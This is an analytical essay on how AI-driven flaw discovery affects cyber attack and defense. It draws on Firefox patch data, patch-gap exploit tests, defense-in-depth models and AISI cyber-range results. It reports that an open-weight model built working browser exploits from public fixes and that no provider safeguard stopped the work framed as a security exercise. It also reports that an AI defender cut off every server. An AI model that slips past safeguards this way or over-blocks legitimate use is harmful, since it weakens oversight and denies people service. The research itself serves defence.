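The first row looks inconsistent with the 271 fixes in the same release because, until the autumn, Mozilla grouped most of the memory errors its own staff found into shared entries. Three of the 41 entries together covered 316 flaws. Mozilla announced on October 13, in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), that each flaw now gets its own entry. The September figure, from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026), predates that announcement, so it may be too low.

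Firefox 159 fixed 167 security flaws, of which 108 were of high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low (Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026)). The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's tools with all 167, but OpenAI's own figure is 81 previously unknown flaws of high severity (The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026)). Even if Mozilla had fixed all 81 in Firefox 159, they would make up less than half of the total. Mozilla probably fixed some of them in other releases, since the advisory for Firefox 158 already credits an OpenAI researcher with at least six.

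Firefox 150 fixed about 354 individual flaws, 316 in the three grouped entries and 38 others. That is twice as many as Firefox 159 fixed. However, Mozilla released a major version about every four weeks in the spring, and Firefox 159 came only two weeks after Firefox 158, so the weekly rate was about 88 flaws in April and 84 in late October. This comparison is rough because smaller updates in between also contained fixes, but it gives no sign that Mozilla was running out of flaws to fix.

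Mozilla rated none of the 167 flaws critical, a rating it reserves for flaws that are already public or that attackers are known to be using. This is mildly encouraging, though a careful attacker could have been using one of them without being noticed.

Security now takes up 27% of Firefox's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). OpenAI and Anthropic let Mozilla use their models for free, so most of its cost now comes from repairing flaws. Ajit Varma, who heads Firefox, is optimistic that engineers are fixing flaws before attackers can use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the many flaws AI is finding could lead to more outages if the industry handles them badly.

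### What saturation would look like

If Mozilla had found nearly every flaw, repeating the same search would find fewer and fewer new ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a team runs one model on unchanged code and finds 400 flaws in the first month, 200 in the second and 100 in the third. If the halving continues, about 100 are left for that model to find. If the team instead finds 400 every month, it can't tell from those counts how many remain.

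Firefox's record is unsuitable for this test because the search effort varied, as it did in Rescorla's data. During 2026 the models improved, Mozilla put more of its engineering time into security, and developers kept changing the code.

OpenAI found its 81 flaws after Mythos had already searched Firefox, which is evidence against saturation in April. But some of the flaws may be in code that developers wrote after Mythos's search. Tracing each flaw to the version where it first appeared, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD, would show how many Mythos missed.

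Even a falling count of new flaws could mislead, because a model that reruns its search will eventually run out of flaws it can find while others remain. To detect those, a defender needs a second searcher that works differently.

### Estimating the total from overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. Suppose two searchers examine the same version of a program independently. The first finds n1 flaws, the second finds n2, and m flaws are on both lists. The second searcher found a share m/n1 of the first one's flaws. If it found the same share of all N flaws, then n2 = N × m/n1, so

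estimated total N = n1 × n2 / m.

In the table, which uses invented numbers, the first searcher always finds 60 flaws and the second always finds 50.

| Flaws on both lists | Estimated total | Found by at least one | Estimated number still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 105 | 495 |
| 15 | 200 | 95 | 105 |
| 40 | 75 | 70 | 5 |

The two searchers do equally well in every row, but they have barely begun in the first row and nearly finished in the last. A rising overlap is therefore a better sign of saturation than the number of fixes. But the estimate is very uncertain when the overlap is small. One more shared flaw in the first row would lower the estimated total from 600 to 500.

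The method undercounts flaws when some are easier to find than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program has 50 easy flaws and 150 hard ones, and each searcher finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each then finds 55, and on average they share about 33.5. The formula gives a total of about 90, which would leave only 14 still hidden, but the real number is more than 120. Two AI models probably find the same flaws easy because their makers train them in similar ways, so an estimate from their overlap is best treated as a minimum.

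The formula doesn't suit OpenAI's results, because they don't give a reliable count of the overlap. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 new flaws and also showed that 30 known ones were more severe than Mozilla had thought (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026)). Those 30 include only known flaws whose rating changed, and the model may have started from existing reports instead of finding the flaws itself. Flaws that Mozilla had already fixed also couldn't turn up in a later search, which lowers the overlap.

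Mozilla could probably do better with data it already has. Its system checks every new report against known flaws to discard duplicates, so it could count how often two methods find the same flaw.

### The patch gap

A fix doesn't protect users until it reaches their computers. The time between a fix becoming public and reaching users is called the patch gap. Firefox is especially exposed during this gap because its source code is public, so a fix can appear there before the release that contains it. Mozilla keeps reports of fixed flaws private until most users have updated (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q1*, 2026), but the changed code can reveal where the flaw was.

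Using such a clue once took a lot of time and expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the research organization Epoch AI tested whether an open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, could now do this work. The researchers used GLM 5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. They tested it offline on the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26, gave it only information that was public when each version came out, and allowed it up to 48 hours per version. To succeed, it had to produce a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

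GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions, for about $1,000 in computing each. Its fastest success took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, although the researchers had described it as a security exercise. Similar attempts against Chrome failed after the team had spent around $100,000.

The $1,000 excludes setup costs. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including the test environment and preliminary trials. An attacker would have to fund similar work once, then spend about $1,000 on each new version. At one release a week, that is about $52,000 a year for as long as the method keeps working, which is a lot for a petty criminal but very little for a state or an organized gang.

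The six successes are also not fully independent, because every attack on the most recent versions combined a flaw from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159, which should make attacks of this kind harder. Ament and colleagues think better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have succeeded against Chrome, so the failure there doesn't prove that Chrome is safe.

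They also explicitly make no claim about how open-weight models will affect the overall balance between attack and defense. They are right not to, because the experiment measured what an attacker can do with a fix that is already public. It did not measure how many flaws defenders removed with similar tools, or how many people a real attacker could lure to a harmful page before those people updated Firefox.

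### How many fixed flaws are exposed at once

Finding more flaws makes the patch gap more important, because each fix is another clue. If fixes become public at a steady rate and each takes the same time to reach users, then

flaws exposed at any moment = fixes per month × delay in months.

| Fixes per month | Delay before users have the fix | Flaws exposed at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | one month | 20 |
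| 400 | one month | 400 |
| 400 | one week | about 92 |
| 400 | a day and a half | about 20 |

With 400 fixes a month and a week's delay (about 0.23 months) in protecting users, about 92 flaws are exposed at any time. Exposure rises because there are 20 times as many fixes, while updates are only four times as fast. To get back to 20 exposed flaws, Mozilla would have to protect users within about a day and a half, which is still longer than the 12 hours GLM 5.3 needed in its fastest attempt.

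Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but the delay also includes the time a fix waits for the next release and the time users take to install it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving them from test versions to the main release faster, and not publishing fixes together when an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping the source code secret would help less than it used to, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out flaws in Windows from the finished updates.

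Each of the 92 exposed flaws was already in the browser before its fix, and anyone who had found it could have used it. The fix reveals the flaw to many more attackers, but after a short time none of them can use it.

Under Rescorla's condition, this trade is worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery is above 50%, assuming public and secret attacks do equal damage. If updates are so fast that public attacks do only a tenth as much damage as secret ones, a chance of just over 9% is enough. If cheap AI makes public attacks twice as damaging as secret ones, the chance has to be above 67%. Mozilla's argument therefore depends heavily on Schneier's condition about speed. AI may also raise the chance of rediscovery, which strengthens the case for fixing flaws even when the fix reveals them.

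### The backlog outside Firefox

Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* predicted that widely used software contained a large backlog of flaws that AI could now find. Mozilla can assign more than a hundred people to a surge of reports and update most of its users automatically, but many projects have only a few volunteers.

Other projects are repairing their flaws much more slowly. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws its models have found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, about 4% have a fix.

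The true share is probably higher, because many reports may have been recent and maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws found with Mythos in one release, more than the ledger's total for all software, so the ledger leaves out much of what defenders find themselves. Still, a gap of more than 4,000 is hard to explain by missing updates alone. A reported flaw that stays open can still be dangerous even if the report is private, because an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw.

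By mid-November, public databases had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, and VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, 2026). The share that attackers exploit stayed close to 1.4%.

If attackers exploited 1.4% of recorded flaws in both years, they exploited fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026. The number would have grown because the total grew, just as more missiles got through at a constant interception rate when the salvo was larger.

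But the comparison may exaggerate the change. Some of the increase comes from changes in how flaws are recorded, such as Mozilla's decision to list each one separately. Recorded flaws also often have fixes, so the 100,000 records partly measure defensive work. On the other hand, attackers may not yet have tried to exploit flaws recorded late in the year. The number of successful break-ins, or the damage they did, would be a better measure of the balance, but neither can be inferred from these figures.

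### When attackers outpace repairs

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, a mathematical model from October 2026, combines how quickly flaws are discovered, the queue for repairs and the growth in attackers' interest. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) cite a recent case in which an attacker directed hundreds of AI agents at newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. The first break-in took less than four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 systems in 48 countries.

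In the model, new flaws appear at random at an average rate γ. The defender discovers each flaw at rate δ, adds it to a queue, and repairs queued flaws one at a time at rate μ. Because new flaws keep arriving, how quickly the queue clears depends on the spare repair capacity, μ − γ. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others at rate λ, exploits the flaw at rate θ, and then leaves. The number of attackers therefore grows at rate λ − θ while the flaw stays open.

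Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

λ − θ < δ and λ − θ < μ − γ.

To succeed, a defender must both find flaws and have the spare capacity to clear them faster than attackers multiply. A defender that is excellent at one but poor at the other still fails.

Their numerical example shows how equal progress on both sides can destabilize a stable situation. They double λ and the rate at which attackers find a flaw for themselves, and they also double the discovery and repair rates. The first two rows below are theirs, and the others follow from their formula.

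| Situation | Attacker growth | Discovery rate | Spare repair capacity | Expected exploits per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 34 |
| AI doubles both sides' rates | 0.55 | 0.50 | 1.20 | no limit |
| The same, with repair effort shifted to discovery | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| The same as row 2, but attackers also exploit and leave twice as fast | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 6.6 |
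| Every rate doubles, including the arrival of new flaws | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 34 |

Attacker growth is the arrival rate minus the departure rate. In the second row, arrivals double but departures don't change, so growth more than triples, from 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 to 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. The defender's spare repair capacity rises even more, from 0.20 to 1.20, but the discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50, which is no longer enough to match attacker growth.

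The last two rows show how much this result depends on which rates stay fixed. If AI also lets attackers finish and move on twice as fast, the expected number of exploits falls well below its original level. If every rate doubles, each flaw attracts as many exploits as before, but twice as many new flaws appear each month, so the total number of exploits doubles. The model shows that equal improvements can favor attackers, but whether they do depends on rates that nobody has measured well.

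For a fixed sum of the discovery and repair rates, the defender minimizes the expected number of exploits by setting the discovery rate equal to the spare repair capacity. In the third row, the defender has the same total as in the second but divides it evenly, and the average drops from infinity to about four. This assumes that the defender can convert repair effort into discovery one for one, which is doubtful when AI does the searching and engineers do most of the repairs. Firefox is probably short of repair capacity, whereas the defender in the example is short of discovery.

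In the model, the average becomes infinite because rare flaws stay open for a very long time while the number of attackers keeps growing. Most flaws still have few exploits or none. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. Since the world has a finite number of computers to attack, the threshold is more useful as a warning that a few neglected flaws could cause most of the damage than as a literal prediction.

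The model leaves out two features of the patch gap, and both omissions make the defender's position look better than it is. First, a flaw in the model is closed once the defender repairs it, so for a browser the repair time would have to include the wait until users install the update. Second, the defender's work in the model has no effect on how fast attackers gather, although publishing a fix can attract them. A third omission makes the defender's position look worse than it is, because attackers in the model can exploit each flaw by itself, while someone attacking Firefox usually needs several that work together.

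## Many attacks on a network with several layers of defense

An attacker who exploits a browser flaw usually controls only one employee's computer. The company's most valuable data sits behind further defenses, such as passwords, firewalls, limits on what each account can do, and software that looks for unusual activity. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, modeled what happens to such a network when AI lets attackers make many more attempts, and found that a few more layers can offset an enormous increase (*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, 2025). This result depends on the layers failing independently, which is often not the case.

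### Getting through every layer

Let p be the chance that a layer fails to stop an attempt, either because the attacker beats it or because it is irrelevant to that attack. If n layers fail independently, an attempt gets through all of them with probability p^n and fails with probability 1 − p^n. The chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p^n)^N, so the chance of at least one break-in is

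L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

In Lohn's example, each layer of defense fails 43% of the time. About one attempt in 4,600 gets through ten such layers, so five attempts have about a 0.1% chance of causing a break-in. Keeping the chance that low against five million attempts takes 27 layers.

| Independent attempts | Layers needed if each fails 43% of the time | Layers needed if each fails 10% of the time |
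|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 19 | 7 |
| 5 million | 27 | 10 |
| 5 billion | 35 | 13 |

The number of layers a network needs grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts, just as the number of interceptors needed per missile grows with the logarithm of the salvo's size. But an interceptor can stop only one missile, while a layer works against every attempt, so a network needs far fewer layers in total than a missile defense needs interceptors.

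If layers and attempts grow in the same proportion, the defender gains quickly. Going from ten layers and five attempts to 20 layers and ten attempts cuts the chance of a break-in from about one in 900 to one in 2 million. If the layers are very weak, however, the attacker gains at first. When each layer fails 90% of the time and the attacker gets one attempt per layer, the expected number of break-ins rises from 0.9 with one layer to 3.5 with ten, then falls to 0.3 with 50.

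The defender can also strengthen its existing layers. For ten layers to hold off five million attempts, each would have to stop 89% of attempts instead of 57%.

The same arithmetic hurts the defender if AI makes attackers more skilled. With 27 layers and five million attempts, increasing p from 43% to 60% raises the chance of a break-in from under 0.1% to over 99%. Without the extra skill, the attackers would need about 8,000 times as many attempts to have the same chance of breaking in.

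### Layers that slow the intruder down

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) calls this first strategy a blockade and contrasts it with delay. Under delay, the intruder would eventually beat every layer, but the defender hopes to find and remove him before he reaches the last one.

Suppose each layer takes the intruder a time τ, and the defender detects him at a constant rate λ. His chance of getting past n layers unseen is then e^(−λτn). If a layer takes a day and detection also takes a day on average, he gets past ten layers about 0.005% of the time. If he becomes twice as fast and the detection rate stays the same, this rises to 0.7%, and if he becomes ten times as fast, to 37%.

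If both sides speed up equally, each attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but the attacker can make more attempts in a year. Lohn shows that a few more layers can offset this too. A change in relative speed is more dangerous, because the defender must double the number of layers to compensate if its advantage is halved.

AI may not speed up every attack. An attacker who sends a deceptive email still has to wait for someone to open it, and many intruders move slowly to avoid setting off alarms. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by limiting file transfers or requiring human approval for risky actions.

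### Attackers who learn from failure

So far a failed attempt has taught the attacker nothing. Lohn also considers an attacker who keeps trying each layer until it breaks and can then pass it freely. Such an attacker fails (1 − p)/p times per layer on average. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability u, and there are N_A attackers, Lohn's formula is

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^N_A.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers of defense. Breaking a layer takes 20 attempts on average, 19 failures and a success, and the defender detects 5% of failures. An attacker therefore has about a one in 2 million chance of going undetected through the 285 failures needed to break all 15 layers. The chance that at least one attacker succeeds is 4.4%. Doubling both the layers and the attackers reduces that chance to about four in 100 million, though Lohn gives two in 100 million.

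However, the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. An attacker who happens to break the layers quickly has fewer failures for the defender to notice, and among 100,000 attackers a few will be very lucky. When the calculation includes this variation in luck, the chance of getting past one layer unseen is p / (1 − u(1 − p)), or 51%.

| Layers | Attackers | Chance of a break-in, average luck | Chance of a break-in, luck varies |
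|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100,000 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 | 200,000 | 0.000004% | 0.04% |

The last column corrects Lohn's calculation. His main conclusion still holds, because doubling both sides still helps the defender greatly. But 15 layers are far too few in this example, and it takes 22 to bring the risk back to about 4%.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, an assumption that favors the defender. But the formula leaves out the possibility that a repair made after catching one attacker may stop others.

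### When one failure opens every layer

An attacker who steals an administrator's login may be able to walk through every layer that accepts it. Layers that run on the same software may share a flaw. Let c be the chance that an attempt beats all the layers together through a shared cause like these. Lohn's paper doesn't include this case, but adding one term to his first formula covers it:

L = 1 − [(1 − c)(1 − p^n)]^N.

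If c is one in a million, the chance that at least one of five million attempts succeeds is about 99%, whether the network has 27 layers or 1,000. The chance that any of five attempts exploits the shared cause is only 0.0005%, so a defender who tests the network a few times would almost certainly miss the problem.

A shared cause also changes the effect of scale. The table assumes that each layer fails 43% of the time and faces 100 attempts.

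| Layers | Attempts | Chance of a break-in, independent layers | Chance with a one-in-a-million shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 19.4% | 19.5% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 0.009% | 0.21% |
| 40 | 4,000 | practically 0 | 0.40% |
| 80 | 8,000 | practically 0 | 0.80% |

Growth on both sides helps the defender up to about 20 layers. Beyond that, more layers barely matter, and more attempts help the attacker.

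This assumes that each attempt has its own chance of exploiting the shared cause, for example because each tries to trick a different administrator. If the shared cause is instead a fatal flaw that the network either has or doesn't have, more attempts can't raise the risk from that flaw above the chance that it exists.

Engineers who build backup systems have also faced this problem. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) warn that claims of independent failure are rarely, if ever, correct. Two programs that each fail once in a thousand uses would fail together once in a million if their failures were independent. In experiments, separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict, although using several was still much safer than relying on one. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong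 against the attacks most likely to get past the others. In principle, the layers could then fail together even less often than if their failures were independent.

Differences in attackers' skill also make layers fail together. Suppose half of all attempts come from experts who beat each layer 80% of the time, and half from novices who beat it 6% of the time. The average chance of beating a layer is still 43%, but a random attempt gets through ten layers 5.4% of the time instead of 0.02%. Lohn is right that assuming equally strong layers is cautious, since layers of unequal strength with the same average are harder to get through, but assuming equally skilled attackers leads to underestimating how often attacks succeed.

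The attempts may not be independent of each other either, which helps the defender. A computer worm repeats the same attack, so a network that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn worries that AI agents will vary their approach. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four older models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. GPT-4o-mini used 98 different strategies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 48, yet Gemini broke into all three services in 85 runs, compared with 56 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini also attacked the same service first in 82 of its runs, so its attempts were less varied than the count of strategies suggests. In Lohn's example, if five million attempts amount to only 5,000 independent ones, the defender needs 19 layers instead of 27.

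### What each layer costs

Shared weaknesses decided the outcome of one experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent attacked a simulated company network of 30 machines, each with a hidden marker to capture. All ten web servers had the same flaw, and they shared a default password with ten employees' computers. The attacker captured 20 markers. When a second AI agent defended one web server, the attacker still captured 18, because the other nine servers were just as easy to enter.

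When AI defenders covered all 30 machines, the attacker captured nothing, because the defenders set firewall rules that made every server unreachable. In a real company, these rules would presumably have shut out customers and employees too. The defenders cost between about $1 and $63 per session to run.

Even security measures that fall short of a shutdown have drawbacks. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists the frustration of remembering thirty passwords among the downsides of a balance that favors attack. If each layer used up 1% of employees' remaining working time, ten layers would leave 90% of it and 27 would leave 76%. A company might reasonably accept a somewhat higher risk of a break-in to avoid losing that time.

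Monitoring also costs more as attacks increase, because each attempt may set off alerts that someone has to check. AI could reduce this cost by dismissing false alarms. Lohn points out that defenders could then make their alarms more sensitive, which would strengthen existing layers.

A new layer can even give the attacker a tool. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran AI attackers against AI defenders ten times on each of two simulated networks, one belonging to a company and the other to a military. The attackers succeeded every time on the company network, and in eight of those ten runs they used the defender's management software to control machines. On the military network they failed or reached a stalemate every time. The design of the network evidently mattered much more than luck in a single run.

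### AI agents against hardened networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run the most demanding of these tests so far. AISI reported that on an earlier, weakly defended simulated network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts and a version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six. At such rates, repeated attempts would help an attacker a lot. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed.

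AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy. It had three separate administrative domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, dedicated workstations for administrators and automatic protection on each machine. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
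|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At the median price, five million attempts would cost $840 million. But the newer models didn't need many attempts, and repetition didn't help the older one in this test. The results fit a large change in p between models much better than a small, fixed chance that attackers overcome by making many attempts.

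Unlike a well-run company, Zero Energy had no security staff or AI agents responding to intrusions, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). This matters because in Lohn's delay formula, an intruder whom nobody is trying to catch always gets through eventually. A configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services sooner than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections and the models' own safeguards.

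The running times give a rough idea of how much protection a security team might add. Suppose the team would detect an intruder after five hours on average. By the delay formula, an intruder who needs 42.6 hours would stay hidden about 0.02% of the time, and one who needs 15.4 hours about 5%. An intruder as fast as the fastest run would stay hidden 35% of the time. If detection takes a day on average, even the 15.4-hour intruder stays hidden more than half the time. These detection times are invented, and an AI agent that had to hide might work more slowly.

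Experiments with active AI defenders offer some support for delaying attackers. On another simulated company network, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that an AI defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. But a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast and still lost 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defense. It failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out. Detection helps only if the defender can then remove the intruder, an ability assumed in Lohn's formula.

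### What a larger computing budget buys

An attacker can also spend more on each attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports results from hacking challenges without active defenders. Each doubling of the number of tokens, or units of text, that a model processed per attempt raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million, and attempts with the larger budget cost about $10 on average.

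AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate might rise from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The larger budget would also cover 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would succeed 72% of the time, so repeated short attempts would work better than one long attempt. If the model instead always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 25 short attempts are no better than one. The average success rate per short attempt is 5% in both cases, so to distinguish them, testers would have to report how often a model succeeds at each task when it tries repeatedly.

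Extra computing may help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared AI agents on hacking challenges and on investigating records of past attacks. With more computing, the agents succeeded more often at hacking, but their investigations did not meaningfully improve. According to The Decoder, AISI explains such differences by saying that more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. An attacker can see at once whether an exploit works, but an investigator may never learn whether a suspicious login was harmless.

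Defenders can get the same quick feedback by attacking their own networks. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several AI models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of their research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. This kind of search could also reveal a shared password or flaw that opens every layer, if the defender makes enough varied attempts.

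## Many organizations, most of them weakly defended

A company that adds layers of defense protects only itself. An attacker who doesn't care which organization he breaches can move on to an easier target. Suppose 1,000 organizations each have a 0.1% chance of a breach this year and their risks are independent. The chance that none is breached is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%. Among 10,000 such organizations, a breach is practically certain. To bring the chance of any breach among the 1,000 down to 1%, each would have to cut its risk a hundredfold, to about 0.001%.

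Attackers gain by this measure as more organizations go online, even if the new ones are as careful as the rest. But the calculation assumes that one breach is enough for the attacker and that each organization pays for its own protection, neither of which is always true.

### When the least careful member decides

Organizations that share a system depend on one another's efforts. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian compares this to residents building a city wall together. In a total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on the sum of their work. In a weakest-link case, attackers will climb over the lowest point, so the outcome depends on whoever builds least. The economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed both cases in 1983, along with a "best-shot" case in which only the highest of several walls matters.

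Suppose a system fails with probability e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts. A company that gains v if the system works and pays c per unit of effort will stop adding effort once the chance of failure falls to c/v, because any more would cost more than it gains. Three companies share the system, and their values of c/v are 1%, 5% and 20%. In the total-effort case, the first company makes all the effort, the other two rely on it, and the system fails 1% of the time. In the weakest-link case, no company gains by making more effort than the third, so the system fails at least 20% of the time.

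Adding companies with different costs makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the lowest c/v in the group can fall but not rise. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the highest c/v can rise but not fall. In Varian's weakest-link model, growth hurts because a larger group is more likely to include a careless company, so adding identical companies makes no difference. In the 63% calculation, growth hurts because each added company is another chance for bad luck.

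### Spreading one budget over many sites

A government guarding many sites has an advantage over separate companies because it can move money to where the danger is greatest. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, Powell (2009) proves that a defender who must divide a budget before the attacker chooses where to strike should always make the attacker's best option as poor as possible.

Suppose three sites are worth 100, 60 and 20 to an attacker, and each unit of defense at a site lowers the expected gain there by 1. With a budget of 60, the defender should spend 50 on the first site, 10 on the second and nothing on the third. The attacker can then expect no more than 50 at any site. If the defender spread the budget evenly, the attacker could expect 80 at the first site.

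Even the best division of a defense budget can't make up for having too many sites to protect. If every site is worth 100 and the budget is 1,000, the defender can fully protect ten sites. With 1,000 sites, each gets one unit of the budget, and the attacker can expect to gain 99. To keep the risk at each site the same, the budget has to grow in proportion to the number of sites.

The defender can escape this problem by spending on something that protects every site at once. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes such spending, on border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations. In the three-site example, suppose 20 units of intelligence work stops half of all attacks before they reach any site. The remaining 40 units can bring the first two sites down to 60 each, and intelligence halves that to 30, compared with 50 when all 60 units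 are spent on individual sites. The same 20 units of intelligence work would also protect a hundred sites.

General protection also leaves attackers no better target to switch to, whereas narrower protection can divert them. After airports installed metal detectors, terrorists hijacked fewer planes but turned to kidnapping. Private companies have the additional problem that nobody divides a common budget among them, so a bank with more security than it needs can't pass the surplus to a hospital.

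### One breach or the total damage

The chance of at least one breach is the right measure when any single breach gives the attacker everything he wants. This would be true if 1,000 contractors all held copies of the same secret design, or if a break-in at any one of them gave access to the network of a customer they all shared.

For most crime, the total damage is more informative. If each organization has a 0.1% risk of being breached, there will be one breach on average among 1,000 organizations and ten among 10,000. Total damage is ten times higher in the larger group, but each organization is just as safe.

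The chance of at least one breach is useless as a measure for a whole country because it is always 100%. The British government's annual *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT and Home Office, 2026) found that 43% of businesses, or about 612,000, had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Most of the incidents were phishing (deceptive messages), and the median cost of a business's most disruptive incident was zero. Only about 5% of affected businesses put that cost at £4,000 or more. Much of the total damage may therefore come from rare, expensive cases, which a survey of about 2,100 businesses can easily miss.

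The damage from an attack can also far exceed what the attacker earns. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) describe the 2017 WannaCry attack, which encrypted files on hundreds of thousands of computers for ransom. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000.

### Paying once to protect everyone

Suppose a defense has a one-time cost F and an additional cost c for each organization it protects. If n organizations share it, the cost for each is

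F/n + c.

With F at $10 million and c at $100, the cost per organization drops sharply as more of them join.

| Organizations | Share of the fixed cost | Total cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,100 |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $1,100 |
| 100,000 | $100 | $200 |
| 1 million | $10 | $110 |
| 10 million | $1 | $101 |

If no organization will pay more than $200, they can't afford the defense until 100,000 of them share the cost. Having more organizations can therefore help the defenders, but how much depends on the measure of success. If the defense cuts each organization's risk of a breach from 0.1% to one in a million, a million protected organizations have the same 63% chance of at least one breach as 1,000 unprotected ones. But the average number of breaches among the million falls from 1,000 to one.

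In a large population, the per-target cost matters most. With a million organizations, halving the fixed cost saves each of them $5, while halving the per-target cost saves each $50. Cheaper ways to find flaws mainly reduce the fixed cost, so at this scale organizations gain more from cheaper ways to install the fixes.

Automatic updates have this cost structure, since a developer writes a fix once and sends it to everyone. They can prevent attacks like WannaCry. Microsoft had released a fix two months before that attack, and any computer that had installed it was immune. The cost per target can be much higher for software built into other products. When developers fixed the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, the makers of firewalls and industrial control systems had to build and test new versions of their products. Their customers waited for weeks, and some never got a fix because the maker had gone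 out of business.

Cloud providers can install fixes for their customers. Murphy and Stone write that cloud services are "categorically" faster at this than systems companies run themselves. This is good evidence that cloud customers are exposed for less time, but weaker evidence that moving to the cloud reduces breaches, because companies that move may also differ in other ways.

Mail filtering works similarly, because a provider that recognizes a fraudulent message once can block it for all its customers. In the British survey, 38% of businesses reported phishing, but this figure can't show how well filtering works, because people mostly notice the messages that get past the filter.

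Smaller companies often share specialists too. In the same survey, 64% of small businesses and 70% of medium ones used an outside security provider, compared with 42% of large ones. Sharing specialists saves less than sharing software when the specialists have to learn each client's systems. Murphy and Stone expect AI tools that review code to spread more easily than tools that monitor networks, because programmers everywhere use the same few languages but every company's network is different.

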